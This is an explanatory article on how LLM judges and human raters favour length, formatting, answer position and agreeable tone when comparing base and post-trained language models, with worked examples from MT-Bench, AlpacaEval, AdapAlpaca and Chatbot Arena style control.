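# Biases of judges and raters when they compare base and post-trained language models

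## When does a judge's bias distort a comparison of base and post-trained models?

Developers build a chat assistant in two stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example instructions paired with good answers. Preference optimisation then trains it to produce the kind of answer that people prefer.

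*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described an early and influential version of the recipe, which turned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Hired contractors wrote good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores an answer by how much the contractors would like it. Finally, the team used those scores to train the language model further. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on the preferences without a separate reward model.

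Suppose someone types "How long should I boil an egg?" A base model treats the line as the start of a document, perhaps a forum page, and might continue with "I always get this wrong. Gran says six minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a firm one. How long should I boil potatoes?" and then carry on about potatoes. A post-trained model might write "Happy to help!", list the same boiling times under a bold heading, and stop. Both texts contain the same facts about eggs, but nearly everyone would pick the tidier second one. Many measurements of post-training record this choice without the reason for it.

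### Raters, judges and their scores

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so a person or a model has to assess the answers. A rater is a human who scores or compares them. A judge is a language model prompted to do the same, much more cheaply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did much to establish judges as credible. On the first turn of MT-Bench, the paper's set of 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of the cases where both picked a winner, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%.

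A judge can give one answer an absolute rating, say from 1 to 10, or make a pairwise choice between two answers to the same prompt, picking the better one or declaring a tie. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that only a rating can express that both answers are bad. But some judges are more severe than others, so ratings from different judges are not directly comparable. Pairwise choices give a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer beats a baseline's, with a tie usually counting as half a win.

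Win rates can't be meaningfully added together, so statisticians convert a win rate p to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A 50% win rate is 0 in log-odds, 60% is about 0.4, 80% is about 1.4 and 95% is about 2.9. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, every contestant has a strength, and the log-odds that one beats another is the difference between their strengths.

Most work bases its definition of a "better" response on three criteria from Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. A helpful assistant attempts the task as concisely and efficiently as it can. An honest one gives accurate information and expresses the right amount of uncertainty. A harmless one is not offensive and declines to aid dangerous acts. These criteria include concision but not length or headings. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with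 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers on the helpfulness task chose the more helpful and honest of two responses, while on the harmlessness task they tried to provoke harmful responses. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, match the criteria to tests with known answers: world knowledge for honesty, instruction following for helpfulness and safety benchmarks for harmlessness. They concede that honesty involves more than knowledge.

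### A shared bias cancels

A judge can have a strong bias and still compare two models fairly. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, write the log-odds that a judge prefers answer A, shown first, to answer B as

(θ_A − θ_B) + c · (x_A − x_B) + κ

Here θ is the quality of an answer, x measures some feature of its presentation, c is how strongly the judge rewards that feature, and κ is the judge's preference for whichever answer comes first. The reward c enters only through the difference x_A − x_B. If both answers have the feature to the same degree, the term is zero, however biased the judge may be. **A bias distorts the comparison only if it concerns a feature on which the two models differ.**

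The numbers in this table are invented. They leave κ out and give the better model a content advantage of 0.4 each time.

| Comparison | Content | Presentation | Total log-odds | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained against base, unbiased judge | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Post-trained against base, biased judge | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 80% |
| Two post-trained models with the same presentation, biased judge | 0.4 | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 | 0.4 | 60% |

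A judge that has ranked chatbots well against each other can still be poor at comparing a chatbot with its own base model. Chatbots differ somewhat in length and formatting, so a judge's biases about these only partly cancel when it compares two chatbots. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is close to the worst case, because presentation is one of the main things that post-training changes.

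Changing the evaluation format does not remove this bias. With absolute ratings, a severe judge lowers both models' scores equally, so the severity cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, but the presentation bonus remains because only one model receives it. The bias also remains if an evaluator compares every model with one fixed assistant, because the base model has a penalty of 1.0 against that assistant and the post-trained model has none. An evaluator also cannot correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed number of percentage points, because its effect on the win rate depends on the content advantage. A bonus of 1.0 raises the win rate by 20 points when the content advantage is 0.4, but by only about 7 points, from 88% to 95%, when the content advantage is 2.0.

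Collecting more comparisons does not help either. Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons can identify only the sum θ + cx. In the invented example, an evaluator could learn that the total is 1.4, but 0.4 of content plus 1.0 of presentation fits the verdicts exactly as well as 1.4 of content and no bias. In 48 sets of real judge verdicts, they found no information about the split, even with 26 times as many comparisons. As Katoch and colleagues put it, extra comparisons narrow the confidence interval around a biased estimate. Separating content from presentation requires outside information, such as trusted labels or the same content written in two styles.

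However, the proof assumes that the feature is a fixed trait of whatever is being ranked. The result applies directly to models if every base answer lacks the feature and every post-trained answer has it. A feature such as length varies from prompt to prompt within one model, and length control uses that variation, though it requires its own assumptions.

Real figures of this shape are as old as MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the base model LLaMA-13B on conversations that users had shared, and called the result Vicuna-13B. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, went from 47.0 to 52.1. GPT-4's average mark for its MT-Bench answers went from 2.61 to 6.39 out of 10. The smaller 7B models are more telling:

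| Model | Fine-tuning data | MMLU | GPT-4's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none (base model) | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B (selected) | about 3,000 conversations, 4.8 million tokens | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B (all) | 370 million tokens | 47.1 | 6.00 |

Training on three thousand conversations produced nearly all of the rise in the judge's score but added very little knowledge. Training on the rest of the data added ten points on MMLU but hardly changed the judge's score. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small, good dataset quickly teaches a model a style that GPT-4 prefers. That seems right, but style doesn't account for all 3.2 points. Their MMLU prompts included five sample questions with answers, which showed the base model what form its answer should take. On MT-Bench, a base model that repeats itself instead of answering the follow-up question has failed at the task, not just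 at style.

### Position bias is a different kind of problem

Judges also favour answers based on their position in the prompt. This bias, κ in the formula, is a useful contrast because it depends on an answer's position and not on which model wrote it.

Early LLM judges often changed their verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. Zheng and colleagues had the same model write two similar answers to each question, then showed them to judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. The test was hard, since even humans could not always tell the answers apart. In tests from March and April 2026, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first differed from one half. Across 21 judges, the difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small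 model Qwen 3 8B.

A judge's position bias can vary with the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second slot on a set of machine-written summaries, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no preference. But for the same Claude model, Norman and colleagues found a deviation of only 0.041 on MT-Bench, and the fit by Xu and colleagues puts the preference near zero on short factual answers. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that even the direction of the preference can change between tasks for the same judge.

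Showing each pair of answers in both orders remedies position bias in a comparison of base and post-trained models, because the base model then gains from its slot as often as it loses. Without this step, the bias can distort the comparison. In the MT-Bench data, Katoch and colleagues found that LLaMA-13B, the only base model there, appeared first far more often than second, and they estimated a slight bias towards the second slot. The bias was about 0.17 in log-odds, or roughly four percentage points when the two answers are equally good.

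Showing both orders has a price, though. The usual rule, from Zheng and colleagues, is to count a win only if the same answer wins in both orders and to call a reversed verdict a tie. The ties pull every win rate towards 50%. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, worked out by how much. Let D be the share of first-slot choices minus the share of second-slot choices when the answers are equally good. Near equality, averaging over both orders multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − D². A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so only 36% of a small gap survives. Put that judge into the invented example, and the 60% win rate becomes 54% and the 80% becomes 64%. (Throwing the reversed verdicts away errs in the other direction. If the two verdicts are independent, it doubles the log-odds, and 60% becomes 69%.)

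Few judges are that bad. Among 15 judges that Liu and colleagues examined, the median kept 93% of its sensitivity after averaging, though Llama-4-Scout kept only 54%. Reversals are also more common when the two texts are close in quality, where they do least harm. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had judges compare school texts that humans had already ranked. In one collection, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict in 96% of the pairs furthest apart and 66% of the closest. Those texts were written by humans, so applying the result to base models is an inference: a raw base model usually loses to a post-trained model by enough that order hardly matters. Order would matter more once in-context examples had narrowed the gap.

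Order effects can also occur in absolute ratings. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, a 2026 paper on six judges, found that ratings shift with the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores. But both models' answers are rated with the same prompt, so much of this effect should cancel too.

Swapping the order of two answers can offset a judge's position bias but not its formatting bias, because the post-trained model's answer keeps its markdown in either position. For some judges, the formatting bias is also much larger. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), five judges compared pairs of identical answers, and their preference for either position never exceeded 0.04. When the same judges compared identical content in markdown (headings, bullets, bold type) and in plain prose, they favoured markdown by 0.10 to 0.76.

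### Better for the user, or better informed?

Whether the presentation bonus is an error depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the purpose is to choose the model that serves customers better, a clear layout, a direct reply and stopping on time are real gains, and an evaluator who subtracted them would understate what post-training does. The egg answer that goes on to discuss potatoes is a worse answer. Zheng and colleagues take this view and criticize the knowledge benchmarks for failing to separate base models from assistants that users clearly prefer.

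A judge can still give too much weight to form. Comparing its preferences with people's shows whether it does, and the result varies with the material. Xu and colleagues found that human scorers of machine-written summaries also favoured longer ones, so correcting for length made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. On a set of answer pairs built to tempt judges with superficial appeal, GPT-4o-mini picked the longer answer 40% of the time, but the human labels favoured it only 13% of the time.

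Layout, tone and stopping on time become confounders when a researcher asks where a model's knowledge or values came from. If the base model already knew about six minutes and ten minutes, post-training did not teach it that. But post-training also introduces layout, tone and stopping on time, which raise the score even though the researcher is not asking about them.

Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included in-context examples. In log-odds, the advantage fell from about 1.7 to 0.9, so roughly half of it disappeared with no change to the base model's weights. The 85% figure is the relevant one for a user who types a bare question, but 71% is closer to measuring what training put into the model. It is still an imperfect measure, because the examples also tell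 GPT-3 what the task is, and the remaining gap may partly reflect how the answers are presented.

Prompting can also draw out values in a base model. Askell and colleagues gave base models a prompt of 14 fictional conversations with an assistant. None showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. Some of the harmlessness attributed to post-training was therefore already available in the base model, at least with a 4,600-word prompt. But post-training also changes content, not just formatting. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

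## How much do longer answers gain from a judge?

To test whether judges favor longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers for MT-Bench that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding any information. They put the rephrased list in front of the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 both preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time (two answers out of 23). The judges always called a tie when the two answers were identical, so they weren't picking at random.

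Models that write more usually also cover more, though, rather than just padding their answers. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) describes an early finding about models with 13 billion parameters, which a judge compared with OpenAI's older model Davinci-003. The models' win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens (distinct words or pieces of words) in their answers. Copying a paragraph adds no unique tokens, so the judge may have been responding to content as well as length.

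AlpacaEval made length bias a practical problem. In this benchmark, the tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo also judges each pair, giving a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The designers did not correct for length at first, because human raters in their data also preferred longer answers. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that longer answers could raise a model's win rate far more than human preferences would have allowed.

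Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told models either to be as concise as possible while still including everything necessary, or to answer with as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers won 22.9% of the time against its ordinary answers, and its verbose answers won 64.3% of the time. That is a difference of 1.8 in log-odds, produced by changing one sentence in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Some of the difference is probably fair, since a concise answer can leave out something the user needed.

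### Estimating the win rate at equal length

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model m beats baseline b on instruction x) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

The logistic function turns log-odds back into a probability. The first term is the difference in strength between the two models, which is what the evaluator wants to know.

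In the second term, ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's answer to the same instruction, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions. The tanh function squeezes the result to between −1 and 1, because the first few hundred extra words should matter more than the next few hundred. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict for this model.

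The third term accounts for how hard each instruction is. The number γ_x describes how hard instruction x is for the baseline, and the ψ terms allow a model to do relatively better or worse on hard instructions. The third term is included to absorb variation that would otherwise make the other two estimates less precise, not to remove a bias.

First, a joint regression over all 120-plus models on the leaderboard estimates γ_x for every instruction. Then a separate regression for each model estimates its θ, φ and ψ, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set ΔL to zero, which removes the length term, and average the resulting probabilities over the 805 instructions.

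In an invented example, the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient is 1 and there is no instruction term. The model's answer to a prompt is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the total is 0.36, which gives the model a 59% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the chance is 40%, so the model looks better than the baseline only because its answer is longer. Doubling the extra length would raise the chance only from 59% to 64%, because tanh(2) is about 0.96.

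On the real leaderboard, the correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). An older version of GPT-4 that gives shorter answers rose 20 places. The largest losses were among open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's preference for longer answers.

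How much of the length effect is left? Converting the published win rates to log-odds gives a less flattering picture than the headline example:

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to verbose | Length-controlled | Raw swing in log-odds | Controlled swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% | 1.80 | 0.39 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% | 0.72 | 0.01 |
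| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% | 1.07 | 0.62 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% to 2.9% | 4.5% to 6.8% | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The control removes nearly all of the swing for Mixtral and most of it for GPT-4 Turbo, but less than half for the next three models and none for Alpaca 7B. The remaining swing could be bias that the regression missed, or the detailed answers could have been better. Alpaca, which is LLaMA-7B after light supervised fine-tuning, is the closest of these models to a base model. But its raw win rates amount to only about 16 to 23 wins out of 805, so its row is weak evidence.

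Another experiment found that the length-controlled win rate still depends on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a version of Llama 3 8B trained to obey length limits. The model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the target length changed. The paper argues that many questions have no correct length, so an evaluation should state the desired length.

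### Length as information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, object to treating length as just a nuisance. They split an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy (roughly, how much of the text a reader could not have predicted from the question). Longer answers tend to have more information mass.

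The judge in Hu and colleagues' tests did not reward length by itself. When they pasted GPT-4 Turbo's answer three times in a row, which tripled the length without adding information, the result lost to the single copy more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. But when they asked for a comprehensive answer, it beat the ordinary one, which beat a concise one.

They then built AdapAlpaca, which controls for length by matching each answer with a reference answer of similar length. GPT-4 wrote references for the AlpacaEval questions in five length ranges, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000. The judge compares a 150-word answer with the reference from the 0–200 range, and a 650-word answer with the one from the 600–800 range. This avoids having to estimate what the judge would have preferred at equal length.

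Hu and colleagues also had humans make the same comparisons. All the answers in this table are from GPT-4 Turbo under different prompts, and the numbers are win rates in percent:

| Prompt | Humans, usual reference | Judge, length-controlled | Humans, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
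| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

They conclude that the length-controlled win rate differs greatly from human preference, by 24 points for the concise answers. That comparison seems unfair because the humans in the first column saw answers of different lengths, whereas the length-controlled figure is supposed to describe answers of equal length. The humans who saw matched references are a better comparison, and the regression differs from their preferences by about 6, 2 and 10 points. Matching is still more accurate, staying within about one point. But its task is easier here, because the judge and the humans looked at exactly the same pairs, while the regression has to predict verdicts on pairs that don't exist.

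The humans also preferred detail, choosing the concise answers over the usual references less often than the judge did (10.8% against 16.0%). An evaluator who wants to predict user satisfaction therefore has some reason not to correct the scores for length.

The most useful result for post-training concerns TÜLU 2, a family of open models that comes in a version with supervised fine-tuning only and a version with DPO on top. Preference optimisation often lengthens answers. Zhao and colleagues note that models trained with DPO can write much longer answers than either the preferred or the rejected ones in their training data, and since common reward models score detailed answers above concise ones, RLHF can have a similar effect. Hu and colleagues measured the gain from DPO with and without matching:

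| Size | Average words, before and after DPO | Win rate, usual reference | Win rate, matched reference | Gain in log-odds, usual | Gain in log-odds, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% | 0.85 | 0.57 |

Matching removes between a sixth and a third of the gain when measured in percentage points, and between a third and almost half in log-odds, which aren't compressed near zero. DPO still helped at every size. Both versions are post-trained models, so these figures describe only the last stage of training, not the full difference from a base model.

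If the extra 80 words contained a useful explanation, matching the answers for length removes a real improvement for the user rather than a bias, though the model may have known the same facts before DPO.

Length matching also has weaknesses, some of which Hu and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that GPT-4 writes equally good answers at every length, but a simple question may not have a good 900-word answer. GPT-4 both wrote the references and judged them. The length groups are also wide, so a 205-word answer can be compared with a reference of up to 400 words. This matters for TÜLU 2, whose average answer lengths are close to 200 words.

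### What length control does to a base model

None of these experiments includes a raw base model, so we have to infer how one would be treated from how the methods work. An example from Zheng and colleagues shows why this is difficult. They asked the base model LLaMA-13B and its fine-tuned version Vicuna-13B how bond purchases by the US Federal Reserve affect daily life, and requested three examples. LLaMA wrote three short lines that all came down to increasing the money supply. Vicuna wrote a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer as more helpful, relevant and detailed. LLaMA's answer was both shorter and worse, so an evaluator can't tell from this pair how the judge would have treated a good short answer.

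AlpacaEval's regression is meant to estimate the effect of length from other prompts, where the same model happened to write more. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) explains that this requires every model to have produced at least some long and some short answers, a condition statisticians call positivity. AlpacaEval doesn't check whether this condition holds, and the paper suggests that violations may have distorted some of its own length-controlled scores.

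A base model could easily violate the condition. Suppose that nearly all of its answers are between two and four standard deviations shorter than the baseline's. Then tanh(ΔL / s) is always between −0.96 and −1.00, which is practically a constant. If the verdicts show total log-odds of about −3, the following explanations fit almost equally well:

| Model term | Length coefficient φ | Length-controlled win rate |
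|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 5% |
| −2 | 1 | 12% |
| −1 | 2 | 27% |

This is the same problem that Xu and colleagues described for features that never vary within a model. Even some weak assistants come close to it. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, Falcon-7B-Instruct's answers averaged 478 characters, compared with 2,049 for the baseline.

The software still reports a score, but the score depends on a penalty that Dubois and colleagues added on large values of φ. The penalty makes the regression attribute losses to the model first and to length second. It was added to counter a trick in which someone cuts most of a model's answers to a few characters and leaves only the best ones intact, so that the correction attributes all the losses to length. With this trick, a set of GPT-4 outputs with a raw win rate of 3.7% got a controlled score of 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it. For a base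 model whose answers are always short without such tampering, however, the penalty favours the first row of the table. The controlled score would stay close to the raw one, and an evaluator might take this as a sign that length hadn't mattered.

The error can also go in the other direction. Some base models may answer certain questions properly and at length, but misread others and stop after a line. Their short answers lose because they are wrong, but the regression attributes part of the loss to length. The correction then removes some of the penalty for real failures, as it does with the truncation trick, though here the answers are short by accident.

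Outputs that run until a token limit cause a different problem. If every text from the base model is equally long, ΔL varies only because the baseline's answers vary in length. The coefficient φ then measures whether the base model does worse on questions that GPT-4 Turbo answers at length, which has little to do with the judge's preference for long answers. Setting ΔL to zero therefore doesn't estimate how the base model would score if it stopped before the limit.

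Before trusting a length-controlled score for a base model, an evaluator should at least plot the two sets of lengths to see whether they overlap. If they don't, *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests prompting the model for longer or shorter answers. A base model may not follow such a request, but in-context examples of different lengths might work. A cruder statistic, the length-balanced win rate, averages the results on prompts where the model wrote more than the baseline and on prompts where it wrote less. It's easier to game than the regression, but it makes a lack of overlap obvious because one of the two groups will be empty.

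AdapAlpaca doesn't need the models' answers to overlap in length, because it matches the length of the reference to that of the model's answer. It would probably suit a base model whose answers are 100 or 150 words long better. It would help little with ten-word answers, which would be compared with references of up to 200 words. If a base model answered in 20 words and then drifted for another 900, its output would be compared with a reference that spent about 900 words on the topic, which wouldn't be a fair comparison either.

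### Do recent judges still favour length?

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 appears contradictory. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the verdict, and found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges. They conclude that length bias has become a minor concern, but warn that they used only one judging prompt and one measure. The correlations are suspiciously low, because if longer answers are better on average, even a perfect judge should produce a clearly positive one. They may therefore reflect the measure more than the judges.

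Padding tests suggest that newer LLM judges penalize padding, though. Earlier work had padded only the worse answer, which reveals a bias toward padding but makes a bias against it look like accuracy. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore padded the better answer as well. They took pairs of correct answers of which one was clearer, and used versions that GPT-4 Turbo had padded with redundant phrases. When the better answer was padded, all five of their LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, switched to the other answer significantly more often than chance would explain. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they also tested, still rewarded padding.

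The newer judges were not obviously wrong, because padding makes a clear answer less clear, and clarity was its only advantage. The judging prompt also gave mixed instructions, to ignore length but consider depth and level of detail. The direction of the preference also varies by judge. In Soumik's tests, Gemini and Llama models favoured filler, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter text.

Natural answers give a different result from padded ones. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and compared them with the verdicts of twelve judges, all from 2025 or earlier. The judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and the humans 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges favoured length more than the humans did, by 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, 6.6 for Claude Sonnet 4, 3.7 for GPT-5 and 2.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.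 (GPT-4o-mini also had the highest correlation in the study by Norman and colleagues, though it was tiny.) In English alone, GPT-5 favoured length less than the humans did.

The gain depended on how much the two answers differed in length. On overall quality, the judges matched the humans almost exactly when the difference was less than a quarter. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose the longer one 9.1 points more often than the humans did. Mikhailov and colleagues point out that longer answers also differ in content, so this gap isn't purely an effect of length. All the answers came from post-trained models, but the answers of a terse base model and its chat version would often differ in length by at least that much.

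Studies in other settings also find that judges prefer longer answers. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which evaluates spoken dialogue, reports a 17.3% preference for longer responses among judges and 12.9% among humans. In medical question answering, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how the same judge ranked different answers to the same question, adjusting for which model wrote them. An answer twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher on average, and 3 places higher in six-turn consultations. Again, the longer answers may have contained more of what a doctor would want to know.

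Recent judges seem to dislike repetition but still give more credit for extra material than people do. If they treat base models the same way, a base model could lose both when it gives a one-line answer against a detailed one and when it repeats itself up to the token limit. The AlpacaEval formula can't represent such a judge because its length term can only rise or only fall as an answer gets longer. A single φ would average the penalties for brevity and rambling, and might come out near zero.

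## Do lists, headings and a friendly tone raise scores by themselves?

Longer answers tend to contain more lists and headings, so a preference for length can look like a preference for formatting. To separate the two, researchers rewrite an answer so that only one feature changes, then check which version wins. They also measure the features of both answers in many ordinary comparisons and use a regression to estimate how much each feature contributed to the verdicts.

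### Rewriting an answer twice

A language model that turns a paragraph into a list may also tidy up the wording, so if the list wins, the wording could be the reason. To deal with this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared two rewrites with each other instead of comparing a rewrite with the original. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to strengthen one feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature.

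The study tested five features on 100 questions each. For length, structure and jargon, it used real questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, which here means validating the user's opinion, it used generated questions that contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, it used questions about language-processing research, where a good answer has to be specific. Three people compared each pair of answers, and their majority vote was the human verdict. Four open reward models and three judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) evaluated the same pairs.

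These are the reward models' results for four of the features:

| Feature added | Reward models chose it | Humans chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than humans | about 50% |

Structure had by far the largest effect, but the humans liked it just as much. Length and jargon are clearer cases of bias, because the reward models chose the altered version far more often than people did. The judges differed from the reward models on sycophancy. They picked the flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time, while the humans were evenly split, so a friendly, agreeable tone raised the judges' scores more than human preferences would justify.

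Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. This figure probably overstates the bias, because the humans often disagreed with each other too. The paper's agreement rates imply that the three raters were unanimous on only about one in six of the length pairs, while three coin flips would all match one time in four (though the raters could also vote for a tie). The overall shares in the table are more trustworthy than the pair-by-pair disagreements, because much of the noise in individual votes averages out.

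The structure result also has problems. The instructions asked the human raters to pay close attention to content and formatting, which may have made them care more about formatting than an ordinary reader would. The appendix's prompt for removing structure is also identical to its prompt for removing sycophancy, and asks GPT-4o to remove agreeable language. This looks like a copying mistake, but it leaves unclear how the plain versions were made.

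The rewrites also don't always hold the content fixed. In the paper's example of added length, the short answer says that exercise reduces stress, and the long one adds that people should jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day. Someone who preferred the long version might have wanted that advice. Rewrites that change how vague an answer is change its content by definition.

When two answers have the same content, even a slight preference for lists can decide nearly every comparison, so the 89.5% shows that the preference is consistent but doesn't measure its strength. Finding out how much better a plain answer would have to be to win anyway requires comparisons in which the content differs too.

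### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has a very large supply of such comparisons, made by human users. In August 2024 its operators at LMSYS, a research group, wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes their answer, which they call style control. It adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁·z(length) + γ₂·z(lists) + γ₃·z(headings) + γ₄·z(bold)

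The β terms are the strengths of the two models. Each z compares how much of a feature the two answers contain, and each γ measures how much that feature sways voters. The regression estimates the β and γ terms together, so a model gets less credit for wins that its style can explain.

LMSYS compute z by dividing the difference between the two answers' feature values by their sum, (f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B), and then normalising the result so that the coefficients are comparable. This ratio is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. AlpacaEval's length control would treat the two pairs alike because both differ by 20 tokens.

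They fitted the model with different sets of features:

| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalising expresses each ratio in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer that is one standard deviation longer beats an otherwise equal answer 56% of the time. An answer with one standard deviation more lists wins less than 51% of the time. Leaving length out of the model more than triples the coefficient for lists, so most of the apparent advantage of lists comes from the length of the answers they appear in. LMSYS conclude that length is the dominant factor and markdown effects are second-order.

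The rankings make formatting look more important than that. These are overall ranks from the same post, where 1 is best and models can share a rank:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

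For Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o-mini, controlling for markdown changed the rank more than controlling for length did. A small coefficient can still matter for a model whose formatting consistently differs from other models', especially when many models have nearly the same score. LMSYS also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but with both controls its overall rank didn't change, and it gained only one place on hard prompts.

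Structure wins almost 90% of the time in one study and barely matters in the other. Both results involve human preferences, so a difference between people and judges can't fully explain the gap. The first study exaggerates the effect because the answers it compares have equal content, as explained above. The second measures formatting crudely. If one answer has no bold text, the ratio is at its maximum whether the other has one bold word or forty, so the regression treats a helpful highlight the same as a page full of them. It also counts a list the same way whether or not the question called for one. The Arena votes also compare assistants that had all learned to format their answers, so a user would seldom have seen a well-formatted answer next to a completely unformatted one.

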